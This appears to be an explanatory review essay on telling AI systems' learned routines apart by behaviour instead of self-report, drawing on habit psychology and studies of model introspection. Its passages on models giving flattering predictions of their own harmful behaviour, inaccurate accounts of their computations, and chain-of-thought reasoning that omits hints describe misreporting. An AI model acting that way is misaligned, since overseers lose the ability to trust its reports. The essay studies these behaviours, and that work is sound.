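# Detecting learned routines in AI systems from their behaviour rather than their self-reports

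## What is a learned routine, and what would count as detecting one?

A learned routine is a procedure that an AI system acquired in training and runs when a familiar cue appears. Nobody wrote the procedure, and the system often cannot describe it correctly. Researchers can instead look for routines in the system's behaviour, including its choices, its errors, the effort it spends and the order of its actions. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychology, which has studied habit in people and animals since the nineteenth century.

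A coding agent is a language model, an AI system that produces text, connected to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a user asks one to correct a misspelt word in a comment, a note for programmers that the computer skips when it runs the program. The agent corrects the word, then runs the style checker, the tests for that file and the whole test suite, in the same order as after every other edit. The correction doesn't change what the program does, so the test results are very unlikely to change.

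We can't tell from the log of one task why the agent ran those three commands. It may have a routine, learned in training, of running them whenever it saves a file. It may be following a written rule in the project that every change must pass the tests. The engineers who built the agent may have added ordinary code that launches the tests after each save, in which case the language model didn't choose to run them. Or the rerun may be a reasonable precaution, since some comments carry settings for other tools and a careless edit to a comment can damage the line below.

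A routine can be good even if it is sometimes wasteful. A check that takes little effort and occasionally prevents a disaster may be worth running every time. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* gives the example of looking both ways before crossing a street, which ideally persists even when there is no traffic.

### How training produces procedures that nobody wrote

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write the code that carries out the calculation, but they do not choose the weights, which start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, works out how a small change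 to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A coding agent's score may depend only on whether the finished software works, not on how the agent wrote it. If the successful attempts tended to include a test run after each edit, training can strengthen the whole pattern, including the runs that contributed nothing to success. Similarly, a network could add numbers correctly by carrying digits from column to column, by recalling sums that were common in its training text, or by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. A score that checks only the answer rewards all three methods equally.

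Associations from training can also conflict with the current task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) conjectures that this is why agents in small grid worlds behave differently when goal-like objects are present, even though the objects have no use there. In games, for example, a key usually means progress, and the goal stated in the prompt may not consistently suppress that association.

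Researchers can copy a trained system's weights but cannot read them as a list of instructions. They can observe several other things while the system works. Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input; they change from one input to the next, while the weights normally stay the same. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. It can influence the answer, because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input for later ones, but it may not describe the computation fully or accurately. An agent's action record is the ordered log of the commands it issued, the files it changed and the results that came back. In the comment case, the log would contain one edit followed by three commands. A self-report is anything a system says about its own tendencies, reasons or procedures, such as the agent's answer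 when the user asks why it ran the tests.

### Habits, automatic processes and algorithms

"Learned routine" is the broadest term used here for acquired behaviour, and it applies whether or not the routine still serves the task. A habit is a learned routine that a cue triggers whether or not its outcome is still wanted. In *Psychology of Habit*, Wood and Rünger (2016) describe human habits in the same way, as activated by recurring context cues and unaltered by short-term changes in goals. Most habits are also fast and rigid and require little thought, but Wood and Rünger do not include these features in their definition.

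A person can have a habit and still override it. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) repeats an example from other psychologists in which a professor walks up to the usual door of an office building, despite knowing that it has recently closed for renovation, then notices the mistake and goes round to another entrance. On the paper's account, the familiar surroundings triggered the old path, and deliberate pursuit of the goal then overrode it. Habits can also agree with goals. A driver who reaches for the seat belt out of habit gets the benefit of safety without having to think of safety each time. Regular, useful behaviour can therefore be habitual, and so can behaviour that the actor corrects a moment later.

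Goal-directed behaviour, by contrast, changes when the value of its outcome, or the link between action and outcome, changes. The coding agent responds to a change in the link if it stops running tests once it learns that the test suite is broken and always reports success, and to a change in value if it stops because the user is about to delete the project. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, set a stricter standard and call an action goal-directed only when it is sensitive to both kinds of change. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, say that actors choose a goal-directed action because they think it leads to something they currently want. A response can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed, and *Bad habits–good goals?* places responses on a continuum between the two.

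An automatic process has some of these features: it runs without intention, takes little effort, is hard to stop, or cannot be reported. Many habits are automatic, but so are some processes that are not habits, such as blinking when something approaches the eye.

An algorithm is a procedure defined by its steps, regardless of what triggers it or how the system acquired it. The carrying method for addition is an algorithm whether a child uses it with effort or a clerk uses it without thinking. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016) distinguishes the observable level, where a process is a transition from an input to an output, from hidden levels, where it consists of smaller processes with their own inputs and outputs. Two systems can match at the observable level and differ at every hidden one. Which algorithm a system uses is a question about the hidden levels, and a record of correct answers may leave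 it completely open.

### Four features that can come apart

In 1994 the social psychologist John Bargh described four features that usually accompany automatic behaviour. People may be unaware of the process and may not have intended to start it. The process is also efficient, meaning that it takes little mental effort, and difficult to control, so people may be unable to stop or alter it once it starts. Bargh did not require all four features for a process to count as automatic.

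The features of automaticity can occur separately because they concern different things: how a process starts, how much effort it takes, whether it can be interrupted and how much of it the person can notice. *Automaticity of Action, Psychology of* (Wheatley and Wegner, 2001) describes the drive to work as beginning with a conscious decision and then running with little monitoring, because practice has joined many small movements into one sequence. The drive is therefore efficient but still intentional. A process can also start without intention and remain under control. *Habits in Dual Process Models* describes habitual responses as starting automatically but remaining largely controllable, much as a dieter can decide to eat only half of what is on the plate.

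Bargh and Chartrand (1999), in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being*, found no consensus on a single set of features of automatic processes. They contrasted practised skills, which people start on purpose and perform without effort, with the early stages of perception, which need neither effort nor intention. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, went further and rejected the widespread practice of sorting mental processes into two types, one intentional, conscious, controllable and inefficient, and the other unintentional, unconscious, uncontrollable and efficient. They argued that this scheme lacks empirical support and contradicts established findings.

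The opposing view is that the features imply one another, for instance because control requires consciousness. Moors points out that one case of control without consciousness would refute that claim. The resulting advice is to name the feature one means when calling a process automatic. Moors also distinguishes two kinds of control that people conflate in everyday speech. A process can lack control because it wasn't caused by a goal to start it, or because a goal to stop it had no effect. A coding agent might rerun tests that nobody requested and still stop at once when told to, and calling this behaviour "automatic" wouldn't show which kind of control it lacked.

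In AI systems, each feature needs a measurable stand-in. A researcher can assess intention by checking whether the prompt or the agent's written plan called for the action, and control by testing whether an explicit instruction prevents it. Effort is harder to measure because a standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so extra effort shows up mainly as more tokens or more actions. In place of awareness, the researcher can measure only whether the system's self-reports are accurate, which doesn't require a view about machine consciousness.

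### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that an agent "just runs the tests out of habit, without realising it" is making three claims: that the agent uses a particular procedure, that the procedure runs regardless of the present goal, and that the agent cannot report it. Any of these can be true without the others. A pupil can recite the steps of long division but will drop them when a calculator is at hand. A person who checks the stove twice when leaving home may describe the habit perfectly and still go back. Fluent speakers use rules of grammar to say whatever they want, but most could not state the rules.

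To establish which procedure a system follows, a researcher needs inputs on which the candidate procedures lead to different behaviour. The coding agent might run its three commands after any saved edit, or it might examine what changed, work out which tests the change could affect, and run the full suite when in doubt. These two procedures produce much the same log after a typical code change, but different logs after a change to a comment or a page of documentation. Inspecting activations can add evidence about the steps between input and output.

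To test whether the procedure ignores the present goal, the researcher keeps the cue and changes the goal, for example by telling the agent that nobody will use the test results. This is a version of what psychologists call outcome devaluation. If the agent stops running the tests, its behaviour responded to the goal, however mechanical it looked before. If it carries on, it may be following a routine, but Balleine and Dezfouli warn that failing a test of goal-direction does not prove a habit, since the actor may be confused or forgetful, or may fail to connect a belief about the outcome with a desire for it. The instruction may also have had no effect because it came thousands of lines earlier in a long session. The manipulation can also be too weak. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that deficient devaluation leads researchers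 to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore ask for positive evidence that a specific cue controls a specific response, in addition to ruling out goal-directed control. For the coding agent, that would mean showing that saving a file triggers the commands and that other events of similar importance do not.

A deeper objection is that all action serves some goal. Psychologists who take this view would say that the professor at the closed door was acting on a leftover goal of using the old entrance. Wood and colleagues reply that the view cannot be tested in practice, because whenever an experiment excludes one goal, its defenders can propose another. The same problem arises with AI. If an agent keeps running tests after the user has lost interest in the results, one can suppose that it aims to satisfy an imagined grader.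 A narrower claim is more useful. Experiments can show whether the agent runs the tests even when the user has no use for the results, but they probably cannot show whether it does so for no goal at all.

Testing reportability requires something to check the report against, so the researcher must first establish the procedure, or its insensitivity to the goal, by other means. A fluent explanation is not enough. Carden and Wood (2018) note that people commonly explain their habits by goals and intentions even when these did not guide what they did, and Wood and Rünger add that people tend to infer from how often they perform a habit that they must have intended it. An agent that says it ran the tests "to make sure nothing broke" gives the reason that almost any text about programming would suggest. Even a correct report does not establish that the system has privileged access, meaning knowledge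 of its own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence would lack, because the agent could have inferred the routine from its own action record, as the user could.

### Behavioural indicators

A behavioural indicator is a measurable pattern in what a system does that is more likely if a learned routine is running. How strongly it supports a routine depends on the rival explanation. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of a routine against a rival by the probability of the observation given the routine, divided by its probability given the rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent with a routine triggered by saving a file reruns the tests after 95 in 100 comment edits, while an agent that decides each time which tests to run does so after 20 in 100. A single rerun then multiplies the odds of the routine by 95/20, or 4.75. If the rival is instead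 an agent that follows a written rule to test every change, and it also reruns the tests 95 times in 100, the multiplier is 1 and the rerun leaves the odds unchanged.

The main indicators are these:

- Persistence after the outcome loses value: the agent keeps running tests whose results nobody will use.
- Takeover by a familiar pattern: a well-known puzzle, altered so that the usual answer is wrong, still draws the usual answer.
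- Interference: accuracy or speed falls when a practised response competes with the one the task requires.
- Low effort: the system answers after very little reasoning where working the problem out afresh would take a good deal.
- Characteristic errors: mistakes fall where one particular procedure would produce them, as when sums go wrong only if they involve a carry.
- Recurring action sequences: the same actions appear in the same order across tasks that have little else in common.

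## Why not simply ask the system?

The user whose coding agent reran every test after a spelling correction could simply ask whether it always does that, and why, and would get a fluent answer within seconds. Psychologists have asked people the same sort of question, and their results help explain what can go wrong when we ask an AI system.

### What people can report about their own minds

When researchers deliberately change a person's behaviour, they can compare the cause they know with the person's own account. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many such experiments. In one, by Zimbardo and colleagues, volunteers took a series of painful electric shocks while learning a task, and the experimenter then asked them to repeat it. Some heard a good reason for the repeat (the research was important) and others a poor one (the experimenter was curious). The volunteers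 given the poor reason learned faster the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks. The usual explanation is that they justified their consent by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad, yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful than the other group did.

Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions while believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion as their old one, so they seem to have changed their minds without noticing.

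People rarely answer such questions with "I don't know". They can't say how their mother's maiden name came to mind, but they readily explain why they like a person or took a job. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people arrive at these explanations by using general theories about what causes what to pick a plausible cause. On this account, a report will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A correct report therefore doesn't prove that the person observed the process, since the theory may have happened to fit the case.

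*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputed *Telling More Than We Can Know* in detail, calling its review selective and arguing that the data could reflect demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to volunteers how they should respond. It also objected to using the similarity between people's explanations of their own behaviour and those given by outside observers as evidence. Similar explanations may mean that both rely on a shared theory, but they would also appear if the person remembered the real cause and the observer guessed it correctly. A test of self-knowledge therefore needs cases in which the shared theory gives the wrong answer.

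Habits are also difficult to self-report because people often don't notice themselves acting on them. The most common habit questionnaire in health psychology, the Self-Report Habit Index, has 12 statements, such as "Behaviour X is something I do without thinking", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other statements cover how often the person does it, how hard it would be not to do it, and whether it is "typically me". Another measure multiplies how often people say they do something by how consistently they say they do it in the same place, mood or company, or at the same time of day. It doesn't require people to judge whether the behaviour is automatic, but it still depends on their memory.

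Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, asked 20 university students to think aloud while answering both kinds of question about snacking, commuting and drinking. They found problems in 150 of the 1,440 responses, about 10%, and 18 of the 20 students had at least one. The most common problem, found in 64 responses, was that students read a statement differently from how its designers meant it. "I do without having to consciously remember" was meant to measure lack of awareness at the start of an action, but one student thought it was about whether a second drink would be memorable afterwards. Some students could not say whether they thought about an action before doing it, or what mood they were usually in at the time. One wondered aloud whether agreeing with a statement about alcohol would sound like an alcoholic's answer.

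Gardner and Tang note that most responses raised no visible problem. But thinking aloud reveals only the difficulties that people voice, so a confident but mistaken answer would seem unproblematic. The students also had weak or moderate habits, and Gardner and Tang could not rule out that the spoken thoughts were themselves rationalisations. They recommended further comparison of the questionnaires with objective indicators such as response times.

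### A correct sum with the wrong explanation

Psychologists can seldom check a person's report against the mental process it describes, but researchers can sometimes do this with a neural network. The best-known example is in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Its researchers traced which internal features contributed to the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

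Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add numbers, rather than a memorised table of sums or the school method of carrying digits. One path roughly estimated the total, the other worked out the last digit precisely, and the model then combined the results. For example, if the estimate places the total in the nineties and the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, the total must end in 5, so it is 95.

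When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method, including carrying the one, which isn't the procedure they found. A reader who checked every line of that explanation would find no mistake, because carrying is a valid way to add the two numbers and gives the right answer.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations written by people, who mostly add by carrying, and a model that predicts such text well will produce the same explanation. To predict the number after "36+59=", it needs an internal method that yields 95, and the text doesn't show how to do this in a single step. Training rewards good predictions in both cases but not a match between the explanation and the internal method, so the two can differ indefinitely. This is only a suggested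 cause, but it closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's account, because the model gives the explanation that almost anybody would give for how sums are done.

Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The untraced part could include some process resembling a carry. The case also covers only one kind of task in one small model that newer ones have since replaced, so we cannot infer from it how often such explanations are wrong. It does show that a model can have a reliable procedure and still give a fluent, standard explanation that describes a different one.

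### Predicting one's own behaviour

A system that cannot describe its steps might still report its tendencies accurately. The coding agent, for example, could be asked how often it reruns the tests after various kinds of edit.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this sort of self-knowledge by having models predict their own behaviour. They used nine behavioural evaluations, on subjects ranging from demographic bias and academic ability to lying under pressure and breaking policies while working as an agent. Each evaluation is divided into conditions, and the model has a measured rate in each one. In the sycophancy evaluation, which tests the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model then predicts its own rate for every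 condition.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Blandfort and Pawar gave a score of 0 to any model that predicted the same rate for every condition, because that prediction does not distinguish risky conditions from safe ones. The correlation does not show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, so they also calculated the bias, which is the average of the predicted rate minus the measured rate.

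They tested twelve model entries from six laboratories. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run once with written reasoning and once without.

When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, which is close to useless. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they were given a record of their own measured behaviour in other conditions, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions from the evaluation. Taken alone, the last figure could be mistaken for modest self-knowledge.

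Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about AI agents in general instead of about the model itself. The coding agent might correctly predict that it will rerun the tests after most changes to code and after few changes to documentation, but someone who had never seen this agent could have predicted the same, because most agents and most programmers behave that way. The prediction would be accurate but contain no information specific to this agent. If a model does have special knowledge of itself, its answer about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answer about AI agents in general, given the same information. The table shows the average correlations with the target model's behaviour.

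| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models asked about themselves (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact evaluation questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions in view, the general question did as well as the personal one; the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Part of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels some of the errors in individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem in another comparison, which matched each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of the others.

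Models also had no advantage in reading records of their own behaviour, since the useful information in them was available to any reader. Given the same history of measured behaviour, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.28 at predicting the remaining conditions, against 0.19 for the models reading about themselves. The models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own history than from another model's.

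Similarity between models does not explain all of their failures to predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it, using the correlation between its rates and the average rates of the other models, *r*, and the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise, *c*. The share of reliable variation specific to the model is at most 1 − (*r*/*c*)². For academic ability this was about 0.04, since models find the same subjects hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there means very little. For breaking policies as an agent it was as high as 0.97, and the models' predictions were still poor even though they differed greatly from one another.

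This last result is the closest to the coding agent, but it is harder to interpret because the models saw only the opening state of a long interaction. They may have failed because it was difficult to foresee what would happen next. After allowing for what the other models' behaviour could predict, the answers based on exact questions still had a weak correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, mostly from the evaluations of sycophancy and demographic bias. Blandfort and Pawar consider such a remaining correlation necessary for self-knowledge but not proof of it, because it could also arise if a model interpreted the questions better than the others did.

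The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for a capable AI agent in general, by 0.15 on average when they had only a description and by 0.09 when they had the exact questions. On academic ability, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves. This bias resembles the student's worry about sounding like an alcoholic, although the cause may be quite different. Because of it, a model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is weak evidence that it won't.

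On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, self-reports from the three frontier models were only 0.02 better than those from smaller models, and the uncertainty was wide enough to include a modest improvement or a modest decline. The frontier models did show signs of being better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general.

### Consistent answers that do not track behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict when it will act in a certain way. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, examined whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others really are. Earlier studies had given models personality questionnaires made for people, so a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour might have meant only that human traits fit models badly. Contreras instead wrote 300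 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times.

The answers were very consistent and fell into five stable groups, which Contreras labelled responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses by the same models to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these responses on the same five traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. The human and AI ratings of a model's behaviour correlated at 0.51 on average. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09.

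Noisy human ratings cannot explain most of this gap, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness is the best test because people agreed most about it, and the correlation between self-reports and human ratings for that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, though with only 25 models the uncertainty range included zero, and the models' self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words they wrote.

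In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across 25 models, self-reported values poorly predicted the advice the models gave. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then advised users to act on impulse.

A system can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. If the coding agent reports in thirty fresh conversations that it runs only the tests an edit could affect, Contreras's results suggest that the repetition shows only that it describes itself consistently. A second model is not an independent check either. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges and at 0.18 with the human raters, so a researcher who relied on AI judges alone would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly good. Contreras treats that difference as suggestive because the study included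 so few models.

### Tendencies that models do describe correctly

Other experiments have had much better results. In most of them, researchers first train a tendency into a model, known as a planted behaviour, so that they can score the model's reports against a known answer.

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without training them to describe it, then asked them about it. One model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Another learned to write insecure code. When asked directly whether they preferred risk or safety, or whether they wrote secure or insecure code, the models tended to answer correctly. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with other models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. With a very small amount of trainable capacity added to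 a single layer, their models described themselves correctly in all of the responses about risk and 85% of those about insecure code.

These results show that models can sometimes report what training has taught them, but the mechanism may be simple. Bozoukov and colleagues produced almost the same rate of correct self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations of a model that had not had this training. The same addition could make the model more likely both to choose the riskier of two lotteries and to answer "risk" when asked "risk or safety?". The description would then depend on the tendency, but the model would not need to examine that tendency to give it. The numbers that produced correct descriptions of risk-taking had little effect on descriptions of insecure code.

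Plunkett and colleagues (2025) set a harder task by training models to use randomly chosen decision weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) explain and repeat the method in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. The model makes choices on behalf of invented characters. For example, Gregor Samsa is buying a washing machine, and the researchers have given him random weights for five attributes, including price and noise. Each machine's score is the weighted sum of its attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1. During training, the model learns to pick the higher-scoring machine in each pair without ever seeing the weights.

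The researchers then estimate the weights from the model's choices and, in a separate conversation, ask the model to state them. Random weights serve the same purpose as Blandfort and Pawar's general question. General knowledge about shoppers or AI doesn't help the model state the weights, because Gregor may prefer loud, expensive machines even though common sense suggests that people want cheap, quiet ones.

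Atkinson and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose accurately well before it could report accurately. Early in training, its choices already followed the hidden weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with those behind its choices at only about 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83 respectively, though the researchers never trained the model to report. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well, but ordinary training did not teach them to report accurately. Two models that behave in nearly the same way can thus differ greatly in whether they can report what they are doing, and a test of behaviour alone won't distinguish them.

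Atkinson and colleagues also estimated which trained parts of the models mattered for making the choice and which mattered for reporting the weights. The two sets of parts overlapped much more in models that reported accurately. These models averaged 0.34 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, while the others averaged 0.08. This is evidence that the more accurate reports drew on the same stored information as the choices, though so far only in this artificial task.

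Researchers can also train a model directly to explain itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing tools for inspecting networks to describe which inputs activate particular internal features of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained several models to give the same descriptions, then tested them on features not seen in training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40 out of 100 on its own features before training and 76 after. Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another family, scored 70 on Llama's features after training. The gap was far wider on complete activations, which the training had not covered, with Llama scoring 50 and Qwen 21.

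Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations, but the advantage they found seems to come largely from having a similar internal format. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target model, did as well as the target on both tests. A much larger Llama model did badly at first and improved sharply once the researchers had trained a translation between its activations and the target's. The advantage could still be very useful for producing explanations, but an outside observer can share it if it is a close relative of the target. Training a model to produce explanations also requires correct explanations from some other method first.

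### Observing a process or recalling a fact

Someone whose family has complained for years about their humming at dinner can correctly report the habit without ever having noticed themselves doing it, because they remember the complaints. Much of the current dispute about AI self-knowledge is over whether models ever do more than recall facts about themselves in this way.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists four conditions for the stronger ability. The model's description of its state must be accurate. The description must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This influence must stay inside the model, since a model that infers its state by reading its earlier output is doing what any reader could do. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely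 express it. For example, if stimulation makes a model likely to say "love", and someone asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because "love" was the next word it was going to produce.

To test this, Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the activations of Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. The most capable models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. In another experiment, more relevant to questions about past actions, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally answered that it was an accident, but it accepted the word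 as intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the experiments do not directly show that the fourth condition is met. More capable models did better, so newer ones may well exceed 20%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, argue that even privileged access is not enough to show introspection. Every computation in a language model uses its hidden states, yet nobody thinks a model introspects when it classifies a film review as positive. They ask for evidence that the model forms a representation of its own processing. On the random decision weights, they accept that the controls against guessing from the input are strong, but repeat Plunkett and colleagues' caution that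 the reports may come from the model's stored knowledge about itself rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

Their own experiments concern two other kinds of evidence. In the first, earlier researchers had sorted sentences by the activations each one produced in a model and found that the model could learn to predict the sorting. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that were given only the input, not the later activations. These did as well as the model, so the task did not require the model to examine its own activations. This is the same argument as the one from Blandfort and Pawar's controls, applied to activations instead of behaviour.

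The second experiment extended Lindsey's by adding trials in which Singh and colleagues left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Two openly available models that had seemed to detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for interference through the prompt, the models could not tell the two apart. They may have registered only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey had tested. They conclude that success on the original test doesn't prove introspection, but not that models lack it.

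Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replied in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They kept the prompt identical and injected a concept at one of ten positions in it, and the model had to name the position or answer that there was no injection. A general sense that something was odd would not identify the position. Three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions, although they had first selected the concepts on which each model did best. Zou and colleagues also found a few components that influenced whether the model reported a change and others that influenced which position it named. They count detecting an anomaly as introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's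 own states, so part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean.

Even the more generous view does not show that models can report learned routines. An injected concept is present in the activations at a particular moment, whereas the coding agent's tendency to rerun tests after comment edits is a pattern across many sessions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a tendency may exist only as a disposition in the weights and not be represented in any single run of the network, in which case looking at current activations would not reveal it. The model may also be unable to report much of what happens within a single run. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary, explains that researchers searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the representations that the model can put into words. Anthropic describes the result as a small collection of patterns with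 a special role compared with the rest of the model's processing. A routine that runs outside that collection could be as hard to report as the two paths for addition.

A recalled fact is as useful as an observed process to someone who only wants to know whether the agent has the routine, provided the fact is true. But if the system changes, a recalled fact can go out of date, as when a person describes a habit they dropped last year. Blandfort and Pawar saw something like this when they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting what they had been trained to predict, though the improvement did not extend broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

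### Which reports are usable

A system's self-report becomes evidence about that system once someone has compared it with the system's behaviour and shown that it predicts the behaviour better than an answer that doesn't rely on self-knowledge. For the coding agent, a researcher could start with several kinds of edit (to comments, documentation, ordinary code and settings files), assign each kind many times, and record how often the agent runs the full test suite. In fresh conversations, the researcher would show the agent the same tasks and ask how often it would run the full suite, then how often a capable coding agent would. Another model should answer both questions as well.

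The informative edits are those after which this agent behaves unusually. Suppose, with invented figures, that it reruns the tests after 95% of code changes and 95% of comment changes, while the prediction for agents in general is 95% for code and 20% for comments. If the agent correctly predicts its behaviour after code changes, it could be relying on knowledge of agents in general. If it predicts 90% for comments, it has departed from the general prediction in the right direction, and a consistent run of such departures would be hard to explain by general knowledge alone. The agent must not have access to its own logs during the test, because it could read the answer there.

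Another check is to change the routine and ask again. If retraining stops the agent from testing after comment edits but its prediction stays at 90%, the report did not describe its present behaviour. An accurate report about one routine also gives little reason to trust reports about others, since the accurate self-descriptions that Bozoukov and colleagues studied were specific to one kind of behaviour.

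Untested self-reports can still suggest what to look for. If an agent mentions rerunning the whole test suite "to be safe", a researcher can search its records for that routine. Where the behaviour can't be measured, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general or using measurements from a similar model, because either is at least as informative as asking the agent about itself and less biased in the agent's favour. That bias is a reason to treat denials of a wasteful or harmful routine with more suspicion than admissions, although a leading question can probably produce a false admission.

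## What do written reasoning and effort reveal?

A self-report comes after the act, in reply to a question. Many models also write a chain of thought before they answer or act, which might show the procedure while it runs. Before rerunning the tests, the coding agent might write, "This edit only touches a comment, so nothing should change. Still, let me run the full suite to be safe." Perhaps this reasoning led to the decision, or perhaps the saved file alone would have triggered the same commands without it.

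Early doubts about the chain of thought came from experiments with hints. A researcher adds a hint to the prompt that favours one answer, such as a remark that an expert would choose C, then checks whether the model switches to C and whether its reasoning mentions the remark. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues found that models can follow such hints while writing plausible reasoning that leaves them out. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. According to the summary in Basu and Chakraborty's *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), these models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. Such an omission shows that the written reasoning is incomplete, but it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer or whether the writing helped.

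### Forced answers, probes and deleted steps

Forced answering cuts a model's reasoning off partway to test which answer it would give at that point. The researcher takes a finished chain of thought, keeps the first few sentences, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the probability the model gives to each possible answer. Repeating this after every sentence produces a curve showing how the probabilities change. If the model already gives 95% probability to its eventual answer, right or wrong, after two sentences out of forty, it probably didn't need the other 38 to reach it. One drawback is that the added phrase gives the model a little more computation, which may let it work out an answer it hadn't yet reached.

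Researchers can use a probe to avoid interrupting the model's reasoning. They record activations from many chains of thought, label each chain with the model's final answer, and train a small classifier to predict that answer from the activations up to a given point. If the classifier does better than chance on new questions, the activations contain information about the coming answer, though the model may not be using it.

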